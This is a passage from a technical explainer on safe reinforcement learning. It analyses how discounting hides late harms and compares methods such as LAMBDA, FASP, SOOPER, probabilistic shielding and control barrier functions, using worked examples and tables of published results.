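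The margins start out very large. An invented problem has 10 states, 2 actions, 20 steps per episode, predictable transitions and a 5% allowed chance that the margins are too small. In a run of 1,000 episodes, an action that the agent has tried 1,000 times still has a margin of about 15.7 per step, although no step can cost more than 1. In a run of a million episodes, the margin after a million tries is about 0.03 per step.

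Margins like these discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, but they shrink only when it tries those actions. DOPE offsets this with optimism. It plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, and it adds a reward bonus for rarely tried actions. When Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier algorithm that had only the reward bonus, it kept returning to the baseline policy for long stretches.

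DOPE protects against late harm because it limits the undiscounted cost of a fixed-length episode, not because its cost estimates are pessimistic. Without discounting, there is no discounting error for the pessimistic margin to correct. If a designer added the same margin to a discounted cost, the margin would depend on the number of tries and the length of the episode, but it would not depend on the delay before the harm.

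### The largest of five estimates

A robot that sees through a camera cannot measure uncertainty by counting its visits to each state. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, an agent that instead measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several models differ.

LAMBDA learns a neural network that predicts what happens next from 64-by-64-pixel images. It keeps an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights, given the data, and draws five sets of weights from it. From each recorded state, it simulates 15 steps of its current policy under each of the five resulting models and estimates the future cost with a cost critic. It keeps the highest of the five cost estimates and the highest of the five reward estimates, so it is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. When the cost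 estimate exceeds the limit, LAMBDA gives cost more weight in training, which moves the policy towards lower cost.

The highest of five cost estimates is a rough upper bound. If the estimates are normally distributed, the highest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the real system's cost behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, it has a one in six chance of exceeding all five estimates.

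LAMBDA's cost discount factor is 0.995. The agent holds each action for two simulator steps, so its 15-step window covers 30 simulator steps. The next table gives the results on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The cost limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Cost per episode after training | Reward after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
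|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 16.7 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 5.9 | 46 |

The trained agent met the limit on all six tasks, which none of the three model-free algorithms in the comparison did. During training, it exceeded the permitted rate on five of the tasks. Its reward on PointPush1 was low because the box the robot pushes hides the goal from the camera. LAMBDA solved the task once the box was partly transparent.

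These costs are lower than the discounted limit alone would explain. The paper defines the constraint without a discount but estimates it with a discounted critic, averaged over states from the whole episode. It does not describe converting the limit to match. An agent that incurred costs at a steady rate could then reach about 62 per episode before the critic's estimate passed 25. Pessimism may explain the difference, but the code may also rescale the limit, since As and colleagues leave many details to the code.

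The ablations, which remove one part of the agent at a time, don't show whether pessimistic cost estimates correct the error. Without the cost term, the agent earned about the same reward on most tasks but ignored the cost limit. Replacing the trained policy with a planner that used the same world model but no critic gave much worse results. The planner failed to find goals that were out of view, whereas LAMBDA usually turned until it saw one.

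The most relevant ablation averages the five models instead of taking the highest estimates. This version was less safe, earned less reward, and failed to solve PointButton1. But it removes both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so it doesn't show how much the pessimism alone improved safety.

No ablation changes the cost discount factor. For new tasks, however, As and colleagues recommend tuning the penalty settings first and then fine-tuning that factor "to improve constraint satisfaction". They evidently thought the choice of discount still mattered with the pessimistic estimate.

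### When the models agree

Suppose a plan has a 0.3 probability of causing a harm of cost 1 at step 150, the discount factor is 0.99, and the cost limit is 0.1. The agent has plenty of data about this hazard, so all five sampled models give the correct probability. Each estimates the discounted cost as 0.3 × 0.99^150, or about 0.066. The highest of the five estimates is therefore also 0.066, and the plan passes, although its expected undiscounted cost is three times the limit.

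In a second case, the harm comes at step 20 with a true probability of 0.11, and data are scarce. The five models put the probability at 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.17. After discounting, their average gives a cost estimate of 0.090, which would pass. The highest gives 0.139, so the agent rejects the plan, correctly, because the true cost of 0.11 is above the limit. Discounting lowered the average estimate by 0.020, and using the highest model instead happened to raise the estimate by 0.049.

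Then the agent collects more data, and all five models converge to 0.11. The highest estimate falls to 0.090, so the agent accepts the plan. Its earlier decision to reject the plan, based on less data, was better.

The table adds a version of the late harm in which the models disagree, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Harm | Models | Average estimate | Highest estimate | Undiscounted cost | Decision |
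|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 150 | Agree | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.30 | Accept |
| Step 150 | Disagree | 0.066 | 0.111 | 0.30 | Reject |
| Step 20 | Disagree | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.11 | Reject |
| Step 20 | Agree | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.11 | Accept |

Taking the highest estimate also has a limited effect, because even a model that predicts the harm with certainty gives it a score of only γ^k. At step 150 this maximum is 0.22, still below the true value of 0.30. From step 230 onwards it is below the limit of 0.1, so the agent would reject the plan only if a model predicted the harm much sooner, however much the models disagree about its probability.

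A bonus added to the cost, as in DOPE, has no such ceiling, but a discounted critic discounts the bonus too. Adding a bonus of 0.05 for uncertainty about a state 150 steps away raises the cost estimate at the moment of decision by only 0.011.

A designer could instead add a fixed margin to every estimate, regardless of what the models predict, which is equivalent to lowering the limit by that amount. A margin of just over 0.034 would be enough to reject the well-understood harm at step 150, but the same harm at step 180 would still pass. The margin would also cut the permitted probability of an immediate harm from 0.1 to less than 0.066.

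### Labels from what happened next

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to make pessimistic cost estimates account for the distant future. They train an agent called FASP entirely on recorded data and name long-horizon safety as a main goal.

FASP first gives each recorded state-action pair a feasibility score. To compute it, FASP takes a window of the next steps in the same recording, multiplies each cost by 0.95 for every step of delay, and keeps the largest result. When costs are 0 or 1, the score is 0.95^k if the first unsafe step comes k steps later, and 0 if there is no unsafe step within the window. FASP labels the pair "unsafe" if its score is above 0.5.

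Next, FASP trains a generator, a network that produces artificial state-action pairs to match a given score and remaining cost. A classifier trained on the labels picks out the artificial pairs that look unsafe. FASP also collects unfamiliar pairs by giving the generator target scores and costs slightly outside the range in the data and keeping the pairs that the generator reconstructs badly.

The cost critic then learns in the usual way, with γ = 0.99, except that its average estimate over the artificial unsafe and unfamiliar pairs must be at least the cost limit. A matching condition keeps the reward critic's estimates low on the same pairs. The policy maximises estimated reward while keeping its average estimated cost within the limit.

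Tao and colleagues derive the amount by which the condition raises a pair's estimate at each training update. It is proportional to the pair's frequency in the artificial data divided by its frequency in the recorded data. Rarely recorded pairs therefore get the largest increases, as in other pessimistic methods. But the "unsafe" label doesn't weaken with more data; a thousand recordings of the same crash produce the same label as ten. FASP differs from DOPE and LAMBDA in this respect, so it can still correct the estimate for a well-understood hazard.

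The correction works only at short range, because the score that produces the labels is discounted too. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the score is below 0.5 when the hazard is more than 13 steps away. In the running example, the car has to start braking 40 metres from the strip. If the recorded driver holds top speed, the label "unsafe" first appears 13 steps, or 26 metres, from the strip, which is 14 metres too late. If the driver brakes fully at 38 metres, the car still enters the strip about 31 steps later, but the score when braking starts is only 0.20.

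The Bellman update passes the increase back to earlier states, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step. For a road that leads to harm after 100 steps, the first labelled state comes 87 steps after the choice of road. About 42% of the increase at that state reaches the choice, provided that the critic learns the whole chain correctly.

The results are strong. The next table compares FASP with CDT, which imitates recorded episodes that match a requested reward and cost, and FISOR, which is designed to prevent all violations. Costs are undiscounted totals divided by the permitted total, so a value below 1 is safe. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes and three training runs.

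| Task | FASP reward | FASP cost | CDT reward | CDT cost | FISOR reward | FISOR cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Car-Circle | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Ball-Circle | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Run | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 2.31 |
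| Drone-Run | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Only FASP, of the eleven methods in the full comparison, was safe on all nine tasks, and on seven of them it had the highest reward of any safe method. Most of its costs were far below the permitted total, so it may have lost some reward by being more cautious than required.

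In another experiment, Tao and colleagues varied the label's threshold, which changes how early the label appears. The second column below is calculated from the definition of the score. It matches the window lengths they report except in the last row, where they report 32 steps and the calculation gives 45, counting the current step.

| Threshold | Farthest harm labelled | CarCircle reward / cost | PointGoal2 reward / cost | AntVelocity reward / cost |
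|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Current step only | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 5 steps ahead | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 13 steps ahead | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 23 steps ahead | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 44 steps ahead | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Earlier labels clearly reduced the cost, but probably not by correcting for the discount. The cost critic uses γ = 0.99, so a harm 13 steps ahead keeps 88% of its weight even without pessimism. The 12% loss can't explain a fall in cost from 2.40 to 0.02. A lower threshold also labels many more pairs as unsafe, which makes the agent more cautious everywhere. At the lowest threshold, the AntVelocity agent was perfectly safe and earned no reward.

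In a further test, the agents were trained on smaller and smaller shares of a driving dataset. FASP stayed within the limit throughout, while an agent that imitated only the safe recordings exceeded it with a quarter of the data. This is the result one would hope for, since pessimism about unfamiliar actions should solve the problem of scarce data. No experiment removes only the unsafe pairs or only the unfamiliar ones, so the contribution of each is unknown.

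The theory is weaker than the results. Tao and colleagues claim rigorous long-horizon guarantees, but they prove only that the cost critic's estimates for the chosen pairs can be raised to the limit, which helps only if the right pairs are chosen. Their bound for the reward critic has a separate flaw. They take it from Thomas and colleagues, who use it for a per-step reward penalty, and apply it to a critic that outputs a discounted total. The bound is still low enough when rewards are never negative, but not when they range from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.99 and a failure delay of 14 steps, it then holds the value of unsafe actions below −1.3, while a safe action may be worth as little as −100.

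### Past cost plus a pessimistic forecast

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, has a more careful guarantee. It starts from a conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, which the theory assumes to be safe. The agent explores with a second, more ambitious policy and falls back on the conservative one when necessary. Before each action at step t, it calculates

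past discounted cost + γ^t·Q(s_t, a_t)

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of taking this action and then following the conservative policy. If the sum is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the conservative policy, and the proof assumes that the agent follows that policy for the rest of the episode.

To make Q pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost of each simulated step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty there. In practice, it measures this uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks. In the theory, the weight on the penalty contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 199 at γ = 0.995. When γ is lower, the future counts for less, so a model error can change the discounted future cost by less and a smaller penalty is enough for the proof. Lowering γ therefore reduces both the weight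 on distant harms and the penalty that might have compensated for that reduction.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every episode of learning. The proof requires, among other conditions, a model whose error margins contain the true values. It does not cover undiscounted cost, and the difference between the two costs grows as the episode goes on.

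Dividing the test by γ^t shows why. The agent takes the action if

Q < (d − past discounted cost)/γ^t

The right side is the growing remaining limit that Sootla and colleagues track. The table shows how high the pessimistic estimate must be to trigger the fallback, for γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.1 and no cost so far.

| Step of the episode | Weight γ^t | Estimate needed to trigger the fallback |
|---|---|---|
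| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| 230 | 0.099 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 2.04 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 15.2 |

A crash that ends the episode has a cost of 1. From step 230 on, the rule therefore allows an action that is certain to cause an immediate crash, even when Q predicts the crash perfectly. Recovery RL, which applies the same threshold afresh at every step, would block that action at any point in the episode. Recovery RL is weak against harm far ahead of the current step. SOOPER shares this weakness and is also weak against harm far from the start of the episode, even when that harm is imminent.

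Uncertainty can still trigger the fallback at step 500, because the penalty has no upper bound. A penalty of about 0.15 at every future step would raise Q to 15. In a familiar state, though, the penalty is close to zero, and a crash predicted this late in the episode can't trigger the fallback on its own.

The experiments show no sign of this problem. Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs, and SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all of their simulated tasks. It did the same on a real remote-controlled race car driving around three tyres, and earned roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy.

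A likely reason is that the ambitious policy chooses its actions from the current state, regardless of the time. In training, its simulated episodes end whenever the fallback would start, and it then receives only the reward the conservative policy would have earned. So it learns to avoid obstacles early in the episode, and presumably still avoids them later, after the rule's checks have stopped. This wouldn't help with a hazard that appears only late in the episode, such as a battery running low.

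Unlike LAMBDA's comparison, one ablation changes the weight on the uncertainty penalty without changing the optimism about reward. The task is to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within a marked range. With more pessimism, the agent kept to the limit more reliably and lost little reward. This is decent evidence, on one task, that pessimism protects against model error. But the cart usually reaches the edge of its range soon after a bad push, so discounting is unlikely to cause much harm in this task.

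## Which methods correct the discounting itself?

A method that corrects the discounting must give late harm more weight even when the agent's estimates are exact. Suppose a designer allows a 10% chance of failure in an episode whose steps run from 0 to 100, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. One plan has a 25% chance of a crash at step 100, and another has a 5% chance of a crash at step 1. The agent should reject the first plan and accept the second. With an ordinary discounted limit of 0.1, it accepts both, because their discounted crash probabilities are 0.092 and 0.050.

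### A tighter limit

The simplest repair keeps the discounted critic and lowers the limit. If T is the last step of the episode, every cost in the episode has a weight of at least γ^T. A designer who wants a failure probability of at most δ can therefore require

E[u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^T·u_T] ≤ δγ^T

where u_t is 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. As noted earlier, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. That number is in turn never larger than the discounted sum divided by γ^T, because every weight in the sum is at least γ^T. The failure probability is therefore at most δγ^T/γ^T, which is δ.

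Mestres and colleagues prove the same guarantee in a slightly different form. They subtract a constant from each step's cost and require the discounted total to be zero or less. For an exact guarantee, the constant is δγ^T(1−γ)/(1−γ^(T+1)). The discount weights from step 0 to step T sum to (1−γ^(T+1))/(1−γ), so the discounted constants sum to δγ^T, the limit above.

In the test, the limit becomes 0.1 × 0.99^100, or about 0.037. The agent now rejects the late hazard, but it also rejects the early one, whose 5% risk is half of what the designer allows. This limit allows a crash at step t with probability up to δγ^(T−t), which is 3.7% at step 1, 6.1% at step 50 and 10% at step 100.

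The limit shrinks quickly in longer episodes. The table gives its value for δ = 0.1.

| γ | T = 40 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0000027 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.037 | 0.0000043 |
| 0.995 | 0.082 | 0.061 | 0.00067 |
| 0.999 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.037 |

No learned critic is accurate enough for a limit of 0.0000043, so the agent will reject many safe actions. The method is practical mainly when γ^T is close to 1, which is also when discounting shrinks later costs the least. In an endless task, γ^T approaches zero, so no positive limit gives the guarantee.

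An agent that checks every action afresh can use a looser limit, because the limit only has to account for discounting between a fatal action and the failure it causes. For the car in the earlier examples, the crash comes at most 41 steps after the fatal action. At γ = 0.99, an exact critic with a limit of 0.1 × 0.99^41, or 0.066, will therefore reject any action with more than a 10% chance of a crash within that time. This bounds the risk of each action, but the risks of many accepted actions can still add up over an episode.

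Mestres and colleagues did not use the tightened constant in their robot experiments. They used δ/(T+1), which spreads the allowance evenly over the steps, as the conversion formula of Ma and colleagues does. The guarantee then weakens from δ to δκ, with

κ = (1−γ^(T+1)) / ((T+1)(1−γ)γ^T)

For the test episode κ is 1.72, so a designer who asks for 10% gets a guarantee of 17%. The corresponding limit of 0.063 happens to classify both test hazards correctly. But the gap between the requested and guaranteed percentages grows with the length of the episode. Their humanoid robot chooses 50 actions a second, so its 10-second episodes have 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, κ would be about 30 for such an episode, and a designer who asked for 10% would get a worthless guarantee of 300%.

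Constraining the failure probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the agent gets so little feedback before a failure. A discounted cost with a small extra penalty near the edge of the safe region worked better. The simulated humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, used here without a safety constraint. A loose guarantee evidently did not prevent good behaviour. However, a walking robot probably falls soon after a mistake, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm that occurs long after its cause.

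### A yes-or-no test for each simulated run

A discounted cost combines how likely harm is with how soon it comes. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. Their shield simulates many possible futures in a learned model and calculates the share that contain no unsafe state. If that share is high enough, the agent takes the action its reward-seeking policy proposes. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to reduce cost chooses the action.

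An unsafe state costs C and any other state costs nothing. Numbering the simulated steps from 1, the shield passes a run of H steps if

c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·c_H < γ^(H−1)·C

The right side is the discounted cost of a single unsafe state at the last step, which is the smallest total an unsafe run can have. A run therefore passes exactly when all its states are safe, whatever the value of γ.

With an accurate model and a window that includes step 100, this method gives the correct result for both test hazards. The designer requires 90% of the runs to pass, and about 75% pass for the late hazard and 95% for the early one.

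In practice the requirement has to be stricter because the count is only an estimate. Goodall and Belardinelli allow a risk of 10% but subtract 9 percentage points for estimation error, so at least 99% of the runs have to pass. They simulate 512 runs, so at most 5 may fail. The early 5% hazard would usually fail this test, but now because of the margin for estimation error, not discounting.

By their first theorem, 512 runs keep the sampling error within 9 points with a probability of 99.95% if the simulator is exact. For a learned simulator, the corresponding theorem gives a probability of only about 75%. For a 30-step look-ahead, it also requires that, in every state, the simulator's probability for any set of next states be within 0.003 of the true value.

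Learned models are unreliable over 100 steps, so the shield simulates 15 steps and uses a critic to estimate the cost of later ones. It adds the critic's estimate at full weight, as in the version described earlier, and compares the total with γ^(T−1)·C, where T is the intended look-ahead of 30 steps. A simulated run therefore fails if a crash is certain to happen within 30 steps after the simulation ends. That extends the look-ahead to 45 steps from now, which makes the shield more cautious than intended.

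Uncertain harm after the window is a more serious problem. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that a result similar to the one for simulated steps holds if the critic is accurate. But a critic outputs an average, and the test has to classify each run as safe or unsafe. Suppose every run ends in a state with a 50% chance of a crash five steps later. At γ = 0.99, an exact critic outputs 0.48C, which is below the threshold of 0.75C. Every run passes, so the shield rates the action as completely safe.

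A run fails the test in this example only if the chance of the crash is at least 7% at γ = 0.9, 78% at γ = 0.99 and 98% at γ = 0.999. Raising γ toward 1 makes the problem worse because it moves the threshold closer to C. A designer could avoid this problem by averaging the critic's estimates over all runs instead of testing each run separately, but then the critic's own discounting would again lower the estimated risk.

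Replanning saves the agent only if it can still avoid the crash once the crash comes inside the 15 simulated steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari video games with safety rules, such as not crashing a car or not running out of oxygen. They compared it with DreamerV3, the agent they built it on, and with a version of DreamerV3 that subtracts an adjustable penalty for violations. The table shows total violations during training and the best score in any episode.

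| Game | DreamerV3: violations / best score | With penalty | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 / 14,738 | 16,802 / 19,832 | 12,638 / 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 / 24 | 359,018 / 24 | 66,248 / 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 / 2,369 | 174,217 / 2,365 | 132,147 / 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 / 97,000 | 567,559 / 97,200 | 10,936 / 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 / 4,860 | 64,679 / 1,940 | 40,147 / 145,550 |

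The shield reduced violations in every game, from 21% fewer in Enduro to 97% fewer in KungFuMaster. In Enduro, however, two agents with no safety mechanism and no learned model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Each result comes from a single training run. The comparison covers the whole system, including the backup policy, so it does not show how much the threshold contributed.

Overriding the agent may also make training less stable. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, applied the same threshold to Safety Gym robots and found that rewards varied widely. They suspect that the reward-seeking policy kept steering into the hazard while the shield kept overriding it. When they also penalised that policy for unsafe behaviour, training became more stable.

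### Dividing by the lost weight

If discounting multiplies an estimate by a known factor, the agent can divide by that factor. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. The designer sets a minimum probability of success, and among the policies that meet it, the agent looks for the one with the lowest running cost, such as energy use.

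Here discounting makes the agent too cautious, as it did with Yun and colleagues' safe-arrival value. A policy that always succeeds after 100 steps scores 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so it would fail a requirement of 50%.

Pan and colleagues define a value V that is −M at the goal and M in unsafe states, where M is a positive constant. In other states, V is roughly γ times the expected value of the next state. They prove that the success probability is at least −V/M whenever V is negative. To recover the weight lost to discounting, they define the compensation factor

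φ = E[γ^N | the agent succeeds]

where N is the number of steps it takes to reach the goal. The corrected estimate of the success probability is −V/(Mφ).

In the earlier safe-arrival example with γ = 0.9, the reliable policy, which always arrives after 40 steps, scored 0.015, and the reckless one, which arrives after 10 steps with probability 0.1, scored 0.035. Dividing each score by its policy's compensation factor, 0.015 for the reliable policy and 0.35 for the reckless one, gives the true arrival probabilities of 1 and 0.1, so the reliable policy now ranks higher.

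This example uses a simpler value function, which gives unsafe states a value of 0. The division is then exact if the agent knows both numbers exactly. With the value function that Pan and colleagues prefer, failures also subtract from the estimate. If a policy reaches the goal in 80% of runs and fails in 20%, both after 10 steps, then −V/M is (0.8 − 0.2)γ^10 and the corrected estimate is 0.6, which errs on the cautious side because the true probability is 0.8.

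The agent learns φ with a neural network trained only on successful runs, labeling each state with γ raised to the number of steps that remained. If the network's output is too low, dividing by it overestimates the success probability. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected estimate, unlike −V/M, is not a certified bound.

Pan and colleagues compared estimated and true probabilities on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent crosses slippery ice and has to avoid holes. The compensated estimates were much closer to the truth and less cautious, but this result appears only as a plot, with no figures for the gap. The comparison was a favourable test because it used the simpler value function, for which the division is exact in theory.

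In simulations of robots and aircraft, agents with the compensation factor had lower running costs than agents without it, and their success rates stayed high enough. These agents used γ = 0.999, at which a success after 100 steps keeps 90% of its weight, so the factor had less to correct than it would have had at γ = 0.99.

Dividing by φ corrects the estimate but does not make it easier to learn. When Pan and colleagues used the factor with both value functions, the simpler one did far worse:

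| Task | Success rate, simpler value | Success rate, preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper | 32% | 94% |
| PointGoal | 45% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 47% | 88% |

They attribute the gap to sparse feedback. The simpler value function gives the agent no signal until it reaches the goal, while the one they prefer can also reflect the distance to the goal.

The same division would work for harm. Dividing the late test hazard's discounted score of 0.092 by 0.37, the weight of a crash at step 100, gives the true probability of 25%. The early hazard comes out at 5%, so both estimates would be correct. But the agent would have to learn this factor from failures, which become rarer as it becomes safer, whereas successes become more common. Complete runs that show when the agent failed also show that it failed, so a designer with enough of them could count the failures instead.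 The factor is useful mainly for interpreting the output of a good discounted critic that the agent already has.

### A failure probability without a discount

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave the discount out of the safety constraint from the start. They compute β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it satisfies

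β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s' | s, a)·β(s')

where P(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s'. The equation has no γ, so harm after 1,000 steps counts as much as harm after one.

Without a discount, the equation can have several solutions. For example, setting β to 1 everywhere also satisfies it, so the algorithm has to find the smallest solution. The usual method starts with 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equation repeatedly. After k rounds, it has computed the lowest probability of failing within k steps. Stopping after 50 rounds therefore has the same effect as a 50-step planning window, and a state that leads to certain failure at step 100 still has a value of 0.

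Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this with interval iteration, an algorithm that computes a lower and an upper bound and stops only when they are close. They use the upper bound, so any remaining error makes the agent more cautious.

The shield gives the agent an allowance q, the largest failure probability it may still incur. At the start, q equals the designer's limit. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for every state that might come next. Their average, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed q, and no state's allowance may be below its β. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules and bases its choices on the current state and allowance keeps the failure probability within the limit, even before the agent has learned anything useful.

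Suppose the agent's risk allowance is 0.1 and the next stretch of road is equally likely to be foggy or clear. The lowest achievable risk is 0.15 in fog and 0.01 in clear weather. The agent can assign 0.15 to fog and 0.05 to clear weather, which average 0.1. If the limit were instead fixed at 0.1 in every state, the agent could not meet it in fog.

The agent in the test can accept the early 5% hazard, but it can't take the road with the late 25% hazard every time. It can still take that road in 40% of episodes if the alternative is completely safe, because 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a designer who wants to rule out the road also needs a limit for each action.

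In six small environments, the shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training, with limits from 0.1% to 5% and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Most of the tasks were grid worlds, such as crossing a bridge over lava where 4% of moves go in a random direction. The largest was a version of Pacman that still had more than 100,000 states after Hamel-De le Court and colleagues removed everything irrelevant to safety, such as the coins.

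Two standard constrained algorithms also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting, because the shielded agents received the safety-relevant transition probabilities in advance, while the others had to learn from experience.

The method's most restrictive assumption is that the designer has a finite model with the right probabilities. If those are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest replacing them with cautious estimates that improve during training, like the pessimistic estimates discussed above. The allowances also enlarge the set of states and actions, which can slow learning. On the bridge tasks, the shielded agent took much longer to converge than an unconstrained one, partly because the safe route is harder to find.

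### Raising γ during training

A designer who needs a discount for training may not need it afterwards. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) therefore start training with a discount and gradually remove it.

A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is positive if the state is unsafe. When the number is zero or below, some available control can keep it from rising above zero. A safety filter uses the function to keep the number at or below zero while changing a controller's actions as little as possible.

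So and colleagues obtain this function from an existing policy. They start from a measure h that is positive exactly in the unsafe states, and define the value V of a state as the highest h that the policy ever reaches from there. If V is zero or below, the policy never enters an unsafe state from there. Because V is a maximum and not a discounted sum, a crash after four seconds gives the same value as the same crash after four hundred.

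V should equal either the highest h over the next stretch of time or the value of V at the end of that stretch, whichever is larger. Training is difficult because a large constant also satisfies this equation in every state, so a network could fit it perfectly while classifying every state as unsafe. To prevent this, So and colleagues add a discount rate λ, which weights an event t seconds away by e^(−λt). For a controller that acts every tenth of a second, λ = 0.1 corresponds to a γ of 0.99 per step, and λ = 0 corresponds to γ = 1. Any rate above zero rules out the constant solution, but it also breaks the condition that makes V a valid barrier function.

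A small example shows how. Suppose h stays close to −1 until the policy crashes after t seconds, and then quickly rises to 1. From their definition of the discounted value, V works out at

V = 2e^(−λt) − 1

This is positive only if the crash comes within ln 2/λ seconds. At λ = 1 this limit is 0.7 seconds, and the filter treats every state with a later crash as safe. The car in the earlier examples can hit the strip almost four seconds after its last chance to stop, so λ has to be below about 0.17, which corresponds to a γ of 0.983. Lowering λ to zero removes the cut-off.

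The schedule starts with a small λ to keep the network away from the constant solution, then lowers λ to zero during training. So et al. also observed that some discounting can help convergence when the initial policy is poor. They leave analyzing this effect to future work, so a designer still has to find a good schedule by trial and error.

A similar trade-off applies to an agent that adds up costs. At γ = 0.99, about 229 full rounds of Bellman updates are enough to guarantee that the critic's largest error falls to a tenth of its initial value. Under a limit of 0.1, the critical delay for harm that is certain to occur is also about 229 steps, because both figures are the number of multiplications by 0.99 needed to get from 1 to 0.1. At γ = 0.999, both are about 2,300. Raising γ to extend the horizon therefore weakens this guarantee on learning speed, but a schedule that raises γ during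 training allows fast learning at first and a long horizon at the end.

A rising γ is less suitable for an agent that learns on a real machine under a fixed discounted limit, because such a limit allows more harm when γ is lower. The constraint would therefore be loosest early in training, when the agent is least competent. The method of So and colleagues avoids this problem by training on recorded runs of an existing policy and using the filter only afterwards.

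They tested their filters on systems as complex as a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state variables and on two real quadcopters. The theory assumes that the same action always has the same result and that the engineer knows the equations of motion. It also covers only the exact V, so an engineer still has to verify the trained network.

### Plans that end in a safe set

A planner can avoid estimating the cost beyond its horizon by ensuring that there won't be any. The designer identifies a terminal safe set, which is a set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The planner then considers only plans that avoid unsafe states and end in this set. A planner that uses such plans only to check and correct another policy's actions is a predictive safety filter.

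Under this rule, an accurate planner that starts with an acceptable plan will always have another. Suppose its current plan is safe and ends in the set. After carrying out the first action, the planner can keep the rest of the plan and add one more action from the known controller. The result is also a safe plan that ends in the set, and the planner can use it if it finds nothing better.

For the car, the set could contain every state in which the distance to the strip is at least the stopping distance. A car braking at 5 m/s² from a speed of v m/s stops in v²/10 metres. The problematic 15-step plan from earlier ends at full speed 30 metres from the strip, where the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the planner rejects it at every γ. From the same starting point, the planner accepts holding speed for one step and then braking, because after 15 steps the car is about 35 metres from the strip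 and needs only 17 to stop.

A small set can limit the car's speed. If the designer knows only that a car standing still outside the strip is safe, every plan has to end with the car at rest. The car can lose at most 7.5 metres per second in 15 steps, so it could never cruise at more than about 7 metres per second, even on an empty road. With this set, the planner needs a window of about 41 steps to use the car's full speed.

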